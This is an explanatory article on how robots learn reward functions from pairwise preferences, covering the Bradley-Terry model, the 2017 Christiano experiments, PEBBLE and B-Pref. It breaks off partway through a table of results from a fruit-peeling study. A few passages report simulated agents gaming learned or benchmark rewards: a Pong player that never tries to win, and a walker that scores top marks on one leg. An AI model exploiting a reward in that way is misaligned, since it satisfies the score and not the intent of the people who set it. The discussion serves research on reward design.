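# Learning robot rewards from human and synthetic preferences: the Bradley-Terry model and its language-conditioned and 3D extensions

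## How pairwise comparisons become a reward function

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what counts as good behaviour when the goal is hard to write as a formula. A person or a program compares two recordings of the robot and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to score behaviour, giving higher scores to the kind that wins comparisons, and the robot then practises to raise its score. Most methods turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

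Over the past decade, roboticists have kept the Bradley-Terry formula almost unchanged, but they have changed how they collect comparisons and what the network takes as input. The judges now include scripts and AI models as well as people. Some methods ask the judges about one named criterion at a time, such as speed. The network's input may come from one camera, several cameras, or a set of 3D points from a depth sensor.

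### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm fold a pair of shorts. The shorts start flat on a surface, in a position that varies between attempts, and the arm makes three folds, each of which halves the garment. To learn this by trial and error (reinforcement learning), the arm needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or moment of its behaviour. Training then adjusts the policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes, to make the total reward over an attempt as large as possible.

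The obvious reward is 1 for folded shorts and 0 for anything else. An untrained policy almost never folds shorts, so nearly all its rewards are 0 and it can't learn which failures came closest. A finer rule could reward each correct step. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), which describes cloth folding as "notoriously difficult to evaluate", scores attempts this way. It gives points for each correct pick and place, counts a pick only if the cloth lifts, and gives slightly more for a pick than a place because a failed lift spoils the attempt. Somebody had to make each of these choices, and the total score is still a poor guide to whether the result looks neat.

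Torne and colleagues had people judge folding attempts on ten criteria: the quality of each of the three folds, the wrinkles in each, the alignment of the finished garment, speed, smoothness of motion, and damage to the surroundings. A hand-written reward would need a formula for each criterion that a computer can evaluate from camera images, and weights to decide, for example, how many extra wrinkles are acceptable to save a second. Mistakes in either matter because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward favours, intended or not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note that for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, a simple reward that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

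A person who can't write a reward function can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially for simulated robots. Absolute scores require a scale that stays the same from one day to the next, which comparisons don't need. The team also tested whether scores make better training data by fitting the network to the true total reward of each clip, which a program supplied. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. A comparison provides at most one bit of information if the person only picks the better clip, so a method needs hundreds or thousands of them.

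### The training loop

Some vocabulary first. The record of one whole attempt is a trajectory, and a short clip cut from it is a segment. Whoever or whatever supplies the judgments is the teacher. One recorded judgment is a preference label, or a synthetic preference if the teacher is a program or an AI model. The reward model is the neural network that learns to act as the reward function. Researchers call the whole procedure preference-based reinforcement learning, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) lays it out as four phases that repeat:

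1. The policy, random at first, acts in its environment, and the system stores segments of what it did, with no rewards attached.
2. The teacher looks at pairs of segments and answers that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights until its scores agree with the answers as well as possible.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores, and the better policy goes back to phase one.

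Christiano and colleagues run the phases in parallel. Trajectories go to the people who compare them, the comparisons go to the reward model, and the updated reward weights go to the policy.

Reinforcement learning on a hard task can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model, a neural network, learns from the small part that people did watch and scores the rest. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, notes that the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms because earlier work had used them successfully with changing rewards.

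### From Thurstone's law to the Bradley-Terry formula

Phase three needs a rule that connects scores to answers, and the rule has to allow for teachers who contradict themselves. Psychologists met this problem long before roboticists did. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, asked how to measure things that have no physical ruler, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings, when all one can get from an observer is "this one is better". He started from the fact that the same observer, given the same two specimens on different days, gives different answers. So the impression that a specimen makes must fluctuate. Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of one specimen form a bell curve around a typical value. Specimen A wins a comparison whenever its impression at that moment lies above B's. The further apart the typical values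 lie, relative to the fluctuations, the more often A wins, and one can run this backwards from the share of wins to the distance:

S(A) − S(B) = x · √( d(A)² + d(B)² − 2c · d(A) · d(B) )

Here S is the scale value, d is the spread of the impressions of each specimen, c is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed share of wins (0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70%). The full law has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone gave five cases with more and more simplifying assumptions. The last, Case V, assumes equal spreads and zero correlation, which gives S(A) − S(B) = 1.41 · x in units of the common spread. Thurstone thought Case V might do for "rough measurement" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be the most useful. Robot learning has nearly always used a close relative of Case V.

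That relative is the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley came to it from food tasting, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls: tasters tire quickly and judge best with only a few samples in front of them. The model gives each item a positive number, its worth w, and sets the chance that A wins at w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same thing for chess in 1929, and L. R. Ford arrived at it independently in 1957. In machine learning people write the worth as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative:

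P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by exp r(A) gives the second. The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, 88% when A leads by 2 and 95% when A leads by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins.

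Thurstone's Case V differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in using the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice and cites a test on preferences among typewriter carbon papers.

### Three attempts and their scores

Suppose there are three attempts at folding the shorts, A, B and C, and that A beats B in seven of ten comparisons and B beats C in eight of ten. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, for A over B and 8 to 2, or 4, for B over C. The Bradley-Terry model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a difference of scores (Agresti, 1992), so odds multiply along a chain. The odds for A over C are therefore 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which gives a predicted probability of 9.33 / 10.33, or about 90%, even though A and C were never compared. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 1.39 and A's is 2.23. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same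 comparisons.

In Bradley's own example, a taste test of four versions of one product, tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared the third and fourth versions. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that tasters would prefer the third to the fourth 62% of the time. This only works if comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data can't determine how the scores of one group relate to the scores of the other.

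Now suppose someone compares A with C ten times, and C wins six. The results form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The fitting procedure still returns the scores that make the observed results most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these depend only on each item's total wins, given how many times each pair was compared. A has won 7 + 4 = 11 times, B has won 3 + 8 = 11 times, and C has won 2 + 6 = 8 times. So A and B get the same score, although A beat B in seven of ten comparisons, and C's score is 0.41 lower.

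| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 50% |
| B beats C | 80% | 60% |
| A beats C | 40% | 60% |

The model's prediction is off by 20 points for every pair. Bradley gives a test for whether a misfit is larger than chance would produce. Here the test statistic is 4.9 with one degree of freedom. Data that followed the Bradley-Terry model would produce a larger value about 3% of the time, though this figure is rough because the counts are small. For the taste test, the statistic was 2.0 with two degrees of freedom, and Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model. In his fairly extensive experience with food and consumer tests, it usually fits well. People training neural networks rarely run such a test because it needs many comparisons of the same pair.

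### From items to segments, and the loss

Segments of robot behaviour differ from products in a taste test mainly in how often each one is compared. In a taste test, each product has its own worth and dozens of tasters compare it. A segment of robot motion is practically unique, and the teacher may see it only once, so the reward model has no separate number for each segment. It computes a reward from the observation and action at each step, and gives similar rewards to steps that look alike. The teacher's answers about one segment therefore also affect the rewards for others, which can make those rewards more or less accurate.

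Christiano and colleagues get from steps to segments by adding. If the model gives step t the reward r(t), the segment has the score R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k), and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the sums:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp R(1) / ( exp R(1) + exp R(2) ) = σ( R(1) − R(2) )

In their experiments, a segment lasted one to two seconds. They did not discount later steps, which amounts to assuming the person doesn't care when in the segment something good happens.

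Training then needs a measure of how badly the current scores predict the labels. Write μ for the label: 1 if the teacher preferred the first segment, 0 if the second. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is

loss = −[ μ · log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) · log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

with natural logarithms. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the teacher actually answered. The total over all pairs is smallest where the labels are most probable, so this is the same criterion that statisticians use for taste tests.

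In an example training step, a teacher compares two segments and prefers the first. The first segment has three steps with rewards 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1, which add up to a score of 0.2. The second has rewards 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 0.5. The model's probability for the teacher's answer is σ(0.2 − 0.5) = σ(−0.3) = 0.43, and the loss is −log 0.43 = 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.43) = −0.57 with respect to the first score and +0.57 with respect to the second. Training moves against the slope, so with a step size of 0.1 the first score rises to 0.26 and the second falls to 0.44. The probability rises to 0.45, and the loss falls to 0.79. If the model had already given the teacher's answer a probability of 95%, the size of the slope would have been only 0.05 and the scores would barely have moved.

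Because the segment's score is a sum, the slope is the same for each step. All three steps of the preferred clip therefore get an equal upward push, even if the arm did nothing useful in one of them. The network needs many comparisons to learn which moments matter. Idle moments appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so over time their upward and downward pushes cancel out.

Teachers do not always have a clear answer. The 1952 taste-test model did not allow ties, and Thurstone's observers also had to choose. The loss above can handle ties unchanged, because μ can be a soft label, a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues record "equally good" as μ = 0.5 and discard pairs that the person cannot compare. In the example above, setting μ = 0.5 pushes the two scores toward each other, with a push of 0.07 on each instead of 0.57. Torne and colleagues instead discard pairs that people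 call equivalent, which loses the information that the two were close.

People also sometimes click the wrong button, at about the same rate however obvious the choice is, but the formula makes a wrong answer ever less probable as the gap between the two segments' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 · P + 0.05, which keeps it between 5% and 95%. A mistake on an easy pair, with a score gap of 10, then has a loss of at most 3 instead of 10, so it affects the scores much less.

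### What the scores leave open

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Thurstone fixed the constant by setting one specimen's score to zero, and Bradley by making the worths add up to 1. For a robot, the constant matters when attempts can end early. Adding a positive amount to each step's reward then favours longer attempts, and adding a negative amount favours shorter ones, but comparisons between clips of equal length can't show which is right. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their test tasks because the conditions for ending an episode revealed what the task was. This also made the constant harmless, since all episodes then had the same length. They then shifted the rewards to an average of zero.

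The scale of the scores is also uncertain. A fitted gap of 2 means that the teacher picks the better segment 88% of the time, which may come from a large difference in quality and a careless teacher, or from a small difference and a careful one. The labels don't show which. The scores are therefore in units of the teacher's noise, and a teacher who never errs provides no unit. Bradley notes that if two of the four products in the taste test had won every comparison against the other two, the estimated worth of the losers would be exactly zero, which as a score is minus infinity. With a neural network and a scripted teacher that never errs, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread apart, so their scale depends on when training stops. Christiano and colleagues limit this spread with a penalty on large weights, which they tune on comparisons kept out of the training set, and they rescale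 the rewards to a fixed spread. The scale matters most when the training algorithm adds another term to the reward, such as a bonus for trying varied actions, because the relative weight of that bonus depends on the scale of the learned reward.

A policy that maximises a reward also favours the option with the higher reward, however small the difference. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that with limited data a reward model easily gives one of two equally good options a slightly higher reward. The policy can then end up never choosing the other option, even though the teacher had no preference between them.

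A more serious problem for robots is behaviour far from anything the teacher has seen. The network outputs a reward for every input, but that reward is a guess where no comparisons constrain it. Early in training the policy flails about, so the first labels cover only flailing and not the situations the policy reaches as it improves. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, in rallies that repeated the same moves endlessly. The network had learned part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Label collection therefore continues as the policy changes.

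If rewards are random, comparisons of expected total reward cannot distinguish two reward distributions with the same average, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes. This ambiguity is mostly harmless because most reinforcement learning depends only on the average.

### What the model assumes about the judge

Thurstone's first requirement was to specify the quality being compared, which can be anything a specimen has more or less of, such as grey value, weight or excellence. The question "Which attempt is better overall?" barely meets this requirement. Torne and colleagues give the example of one attempt that is faster and another that is safer, where the answer depends on which quality the judge has in mind. They ask about each criterion separately and name it in words. Bradley found a similar problem in comparisons of food. When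 his model failed to fit, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and he suspected that judges responded to that characteristic whenever a product had it.

Pooling comparisons from judges with different tastes can hide their preferences. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two people compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. Fitting a single set of scores to the pooled answers makes the diets look about equally good, with a test statistic of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom. But the statistic for disagreement between the judges is 8.30, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The pooled scores therefore suggest near indifference, even though both judges had clear preferences.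 Robot datasets often pool labels from several annotators without testing for such disagreement.

The formula also assumes equal noise on all pairs, so the same gap in scores always gives the same probability. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through a case where this assumption fails. Three specimens A, B and C get harder to judge in that order, with the spread of impressions growing by half each time. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B in 71%. On Thurstone's scale, the step from B to C is 1.5 times as large as the step from A to B, but the extra noise hides the difference. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the percentages, so it would make both steps 0.90. In robot video, the hard pairs may be those where the gripper covers the cloth or the folds differ by a single crease. A split vote on such a pair can mean that the attempts are about equally good or that nobody could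 see them properly, and the fitted scores are the same either way. *B-Pref* acknowledges that assuming the wrong kind of noise can lead to poor inference about what the teacher prefers. Much of the later research studies how real and simulated teachers depart from the model's noise assumption.

Bradley-Terry also rules out circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model requires A to beat C at least as often as either of those. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) states that human preferences are often not transitive in this way and that a single number cannot represent them well. Pooled preferences can be circular even if each judge is consistent. For example, a judge who cares most about speed might rank three folding attempts A, B, C, one who cares about wrinkles might rank them B, C, A, and one who looks at alignment might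 rank them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds its intransitive test cases by combining sub-populations like these. It seems less clear how often circular preferences occur for robot clips. Labels for pairs that the teacher sees only once can't reveal them, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that they are rare.

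The last assumption is that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards at each of its moments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this the dominant preference model and contrasts it with one in which people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done from the same starting point. In one example, two segments each have a total reward of −2, but one is the best possible from its starting point and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The sum rule gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. Putting negative regret into the same formula instead gives the first segment a 98% chance, and the authors expect most readers to prefer it. With the shorts, a similar pair might be a clip in which the arm makes good progress on a rumpled garment and one in which it fumbles with a garment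 that is already nearly folded.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested both rules against choices by real people, and the regret rule did better across numerous evaluations. This is decent evidence against the sum rule as a description of how people choose. The paper leaves deep learning to future work, though, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for a large network on camera images. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two rules coincide when both segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and chance doesn't affect the outcome of an action. Comparing whole attempts from an identical starting layout therefore nearly removes the difference between the rules, but it yields fewer labels per hour of video.

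### Scores and direct comparators

A direct comparator takes two items and returns a verdict, or a probability that the first is better, without scoring either one. Bradley describes the statistical version as a model with a free probability for every pair. For four products it has six numbers, compared with three in Bradley-Terry. This model fits any table of results perfectly, including circular preferences, so in the example with A, B and C it would return 70%, 80% and 40%. It cannot predict results for pairs that nobody compared.

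A neural comparator generalises to new pairs because it learns from what the two clips look like, but its form does not keep its answers consistent. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It may even change its answer when the order of A and B is swapped, whereas with scores the probabilities that A is preferred to B and that B is preferred to A always add up to 1. However, a comparator can look at both clips at once and notice a single crease that differs between them, which a model that scores each clip alone cannot do.

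A score is much more useful than a comparator for training a policy, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each moment and a comparator only gives verdicts about pairs. Scoring also takes fewer evaluations. To rank 1,000 clips, a reward model scores each clip once, while a comparator that judges every pair makes 499,500 comparisons. A common arrangement in robotics therefore uses both, training a Bradley-Terry reward model on the comparator's verdicts. Any cycles in those verdicts disappear in the reward model's scores, as in the table of three attempts.

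*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does without the reward model. It treats training as a game in which the policy competes with itself for the teacher's approval, and it looks for a minimax winner, a way of behaving that no rival beats more than half the time. If preferences have no circles, that is the best option, and the paper reports results comparable to methods with a reward model when the teacher's answers are noisy. With circles, the two approaches give different answers. For the three folding attempts above, the minimax winner is a mixture that plays A half of the time, C a third of the time and B a sixth of the time, and it wins exactly half of its comparisons against any single attempt. The Bradley-Terry scores put A and B level at the top and C last, but the mixture plays C twice as often as B because C is the one that beats A. It is unclear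 whether anyone would want a robot that switches between three ways of folding. The approach also needs a teacher to keep judging fresh pairs for as long as training runs, which is practical with an automatic teacher but much less so with people.

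## People comparing short clips: the 2017 experiments, PEBBLE and later work

People answer slowly and get tired, so early work on robot preferences largely tried to learn more from each answer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) did this by making the reward function so simple that a few answers determine it, and by choosing the questions well.

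### Questions that rule out weightings

The test case was a simulated car driving among other moving cars. The person sees two trajectories of the car and picks one. The designer defines a set of features in advance, which might include the car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so learning it means finding a handful of weights.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, speed and clearance from other cars, and the person prefers a trajectory that is 2 units faster but has 1 unit less clearance. Then 2 · w(speed) − w(clearance) must be positive, so the weight on clearance must be less than twice the weight on speed. The answer rules out all other weightings. Before asking, the program works out how much of the remaining range of weightings each possible answer would remove, and it picks a question that removes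 a lot whichever way the person answers. The ideal question halves the range, so ten of them would leave less than a thousandth of it if the person never erred. Because people do err, the method keeps a probability for every weighting and lowers it for those that the answers contradict.

The program also generates the trajectories it asks about, within the limits of the car's dynamics, instead of picking them from recordings. In the driving simulator, it converged on the intended reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate them. Sadigh and colleagues then ran a user study.

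Judging a question by how much of the range of weightings it removes has a flaw if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. When someone compares two identical trajectories, every weighting predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so either answer halves the unnormalized probability of every weighting. By that measure the question removes half of the range, the most that any question can guarantee, although the answer contains no information. Information gain is a better measure because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person's own noise. It is zero for the identical pair and nearly one bit for a pair that splits the weightings cleanly. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends information gain because it also leads to questions that people find easier. Questions chosen only to reduce the robot's uncertainty may be very hard to answer, and hard questions produce wrong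 answers and indecision.

The weighted sum itself is a bigger limitation, because somebody has to define the features. That is feasible for a car, but for a folded garment it is most of the work of writing a reward by hand. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues note that some methods for learning rewards from demonstrations also need a rigid structure such as a weighted sum, while more flexible ones need far more data. They proposed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships. Most later work on robots used neural networks and accepted the need for more data.

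### Seven hundred answers per robot

Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a small neural network that reads the robot's observations directly. They tested it on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward. Contractors did most of the judging. For the hopper, they were asked to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right or, if that was roughly a tie, the one in which it is higher. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average.

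A longer clip gives more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, and beyond a certain length their answer time grew in proportion to clip length. The team used the shortest clips in that proportional range, which were about 1.5 seconds long for the robots.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, so their predictions differ more where there is less data. The system rescales the three outputs to a common range and averages them to get the reward.

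The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and sends out the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, they can't all be right, and an answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give it 50%, the clips are probably about equally good, and the networks would learn little from the answer. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

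A quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained robot, and the rate of questions then fell as training went on.

With 700 human answers per task, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The team also tested a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 scripted answers, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. On the ant task, human answers clearly produced better results than scripted ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer an ant that stands upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

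These results are good but rest on limited evidence. Each curve for human answers comes from a single training run, and one of the authors supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. The true rewards were also simple quadratic functions of the robot's positions and velocities, and the paper acknowledges that a simpler reward model would have been enough. On seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 human answers per game, with mixed results. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips are confusing to watch.

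For behaviours that have no existing reward, the authors gave the answers themselves. They taught the hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 answers in under an hour. Across the experiments with human feedback, labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so labelling was no longer by far the largest expense. This comparison applies to simulated robots, whose practice costs nothing beyond the computing.

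### PEBBLE and the reuse of old experience

Christiano and colleagues used a training algorithm that learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. Such algorithms cope well with a changing reward but need a great deal of practice. Off-policy algorithms need much less because they store all past experience and train on it repeatedly, but the stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. If the system saved a reward of 0.8 when the gripper knocked against a drawer, and later answers lowered the model's reward for that moment to 0.1, the policy keeps learning from the 0.8.

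In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, the program replaces each stored reward in its memory with the new model's reward. The reward model is a small network that can score the whole memory quickly, so no person has to look at anything again.

Relabelling saves human effort because each answer also corrects the rewards for everything the robot has already tried. With an algorithm that discards past experience, an answer affects the policy only through what the robot does afterwards, so the robot has to repeat similar mistakes under the new reward before it can learn from them. In one of the harder tasks, PEBBLE collected 128 answers after every 4,800 steps of practice. After 25,000 answers, the memory holds about 940,000 steps, and the last 128 answers can change the reward on all of them. The robot also needs less practice,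 so people don't have to keep answering questions over millions of steps of changing behaviour.

PEBBLE's other new part is a period of exploration before the first question to the teacher. An untrained robot moves at random, so a person comparing two clips of it can give little useful feedback. During exploration, the reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states, so the robot gets more reward for reaching unfamiliar states. After 10,000 steps, the robot's clips differ in ways a teacher can judge. PEBBLE also stores these steps, so the policy can learn from them once there is a reward model.

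On three simulated walking tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher and performed as well as its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. A modern version of the 2017 method performed worse than its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also added PEBBLE's components one at a time on a four-legged robot. Relabelling improved performance greatly, and exploration beforehand improved it further.

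They then moved to Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tried six of them. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward on all six and beat the 2017 method on each. But the number of answers grew enormously. At the 3 to 5 seconds that the contractors of 2017 needed per answer, the budgets translate into these amounts of human time:

| Meta-World task | Answers allowed | Human time at 3–5 seconds each |
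|---|---|---|
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2 to 14 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 21 to 69 hours |

A script, not a person, gave these answers by comparing the true rewards of the two clips, which lasted ten steps each. While it was giving answers, the clips it compared contained about one step for every two the arm took, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. PEBBLE's manipulation results are therefore strong evidence that relabelling and exploration work, but weak evidence that a person could teach an arm to open a drawer this way.

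The experiments with real people were much smaller, and the authors gave the answers themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per task. They taught the hopper to do a backflip and a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers each, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also found that a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human answers, it walked on both. The benchmark's reward didn't require the walker to use both legs, but people watching the clips could see the problem immediately.

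### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

A script that reads the true reward is a strange stand-in for a person. It never errs, and it can sort two clips whose totals differ by a millionth. PEBBLE's authors and Anca Dragan, who had also worked on the 2017 driving study, built *B-Pref* to find out how much this matters. The benchmark includes two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with a script that can deviate from perfect answers in five ways, one at a time:

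- The noisy teacher picks the better clip with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the difference in true reward.
- The erring teacher works out the right answer and then flips it one time in ten.
- The skipping teacher throws out a pair if neither clip earns much reward.
- The tying teacher answers "equally good" if the two totals are close.
- The short-sighted teacher gives less weight to the early steps of a clip, multiplying the weight by 0.9 for each step further back from the end.

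The threshold for skipping and tying is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward for a clip of that length, so it rises as the robot improves. The short-sighted teacher gives the last seven steps of a 50-step clip more than half of the total weight, and gives the first step about half a percent of the weight of the last.

*B-Pref* scores each method over ten runs per setting, using success rate on the arm tasks and, on the other tasks, the true reward earned as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning earns when trained on the true reward. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and erring ones. The drops in performance therefore came from wrong answers rather than missing ones. The paper's discussion doesn't put the short-sighted teacher in either group.

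On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped comparisons or called ties even beat the perfect teacher, probably because a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are practically the same. Training on that choice pushes the clips' scores apart over a difference that doesn't matter, whereas training on a tie pulls them together.

### What the errors mean for equal noise

The noisy teacher's answers come from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they satisfy the model's equal-noise assumption exactly. Performance still fell, because each noisy answer carries less information and the number of answers is fixed. The teacher's error rate depends on the units of the task's reward. If one clip earns 10 points more than the other, the teacher errs about once in 22,000 answers. If all the rewards are divided by ten, the gap becomes 1 and the teacher errs 27% of the time. The tasks have different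 reward scales, so the same noisy teacher may err rarely in one task and often in another.

The erring teacher doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, because it is wrong one time in ten however clear the choice is. At that error rate, an answer contains at most 0.53 bits, about half as much as a reliable one, so even a method that handled the errors perfectly would need nearly twice as many answers. *B-Pref* doesn't separate this unavoidable loss from the loss caused by using the wrong formula.

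The paper tested one remedy for the erring teacher's mistakes, training on softened answers (0.95 in place of 1 and 0.05 in place of 0), and found only marginal gains. It presents this as following Christiano and colleagues, but they allowed for random answers by softening the model's prediction, not the answer. If the teacher wrongly picks a clip that the model scores 10 points lower, their version limits the loss to about 3, and the mistake has almost no effect on the scores. With a softened answer, the loss is still about 9.5, and the mistake pushes the scores almost as hard as it would without softening. The result therefore isn't a fair test of the 2017 allowance for random answers.

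None of the five teachers models differences in how hard pairs are to see. For real people, the assumption that all pairs are equally easy to see is the most doubtful part of the equal-noise assumption. The short-sighted teacher comes closest to modeling such differences, since its answer depends on when in the clip the reward arrived. The evidence on real people is indirect. In the 2017 experiments, human answers were as useful as scripted ones on some tasks and half as useful on others, which suggests that the noise varies from task to task.

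Uneven noise matters because the loss treats every answer as equally reliable, so a guess about two barely visible clips moves the scores as much as a careful choice. Choosing uncertain pairs may make this worse. PEBBLE asked about the pairs where its model's prediction was closest to 50%, and these are often the hardest for a person to judge. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs this way or by the ensemble's disagreement worked better than choosing them at random, even though the scripted teacher that could call ties answered "equal" more often. However, a script has no trouble judging close pairs, unlike a tired person.

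The good results for skipping and tying suggest letting people decline to answer as a precaution. This is an extrapolation, because *B-Pref*'s skipping teacher discards pairs when both clips are bad, not when they are hard to see. Still, a skipped pair loses only one label, while a wrong label can pull the scores in the wrong direction. The 2017 instructions for the Atari games instead asked contractors to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum.

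### A knife, an apple and one judge

Most of this work was done in simulation, but by 2026 people were also judging real robots on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. Torne and colleagues' shorts are one example. Another is *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot arm peels fruit and vegetables. A good peel is long, thin and even, and doesn't cut into the flesh. The robot has two cameras and a force sensor near its wrist, because a slight change in pressure or angle can make the blade slip or dig in.

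A person first steered the robot arm through 150 single peeling strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a base policy learned to imitate them. One expert then scored each whole stroke from 0 to 9 on a fixed scale, where 3 means too short, 7 means long but thick, and 9 means long and thin. The expert also sorted the thickness of the peel into one of six categories twice per second of the stroke.

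These labels are ratings, not comparisons, and the method does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Lin and colleagues use a table to convert each label into a number between 0 and 1, then combine the two kinds of label into one reward for each moment, with thickness weighted 85% for apples and 75% for potatoes. They train a network to predict this reward by minimising the squared error. On strokes not seen in training, the network ordered more than 90% of pairs the same way as the expert's labels.

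A second small network learns corrections to the base policy's movements from the same recorded strokes, so the arm doesn't practise by trial and error. Moments with a high reward count for more in the network's training. The base policy stays frozen, so the arm keeps the contact skills it already has. Lin and colleagues compared this method with the base policy alone and with versions that used only one kind of label. Each result comes from five trials, and a trial counts as a success if its score is above 3.

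| Policy | Apple: success | Apple: mean score | Potato: success | Potato: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Corrected with thickness labels only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
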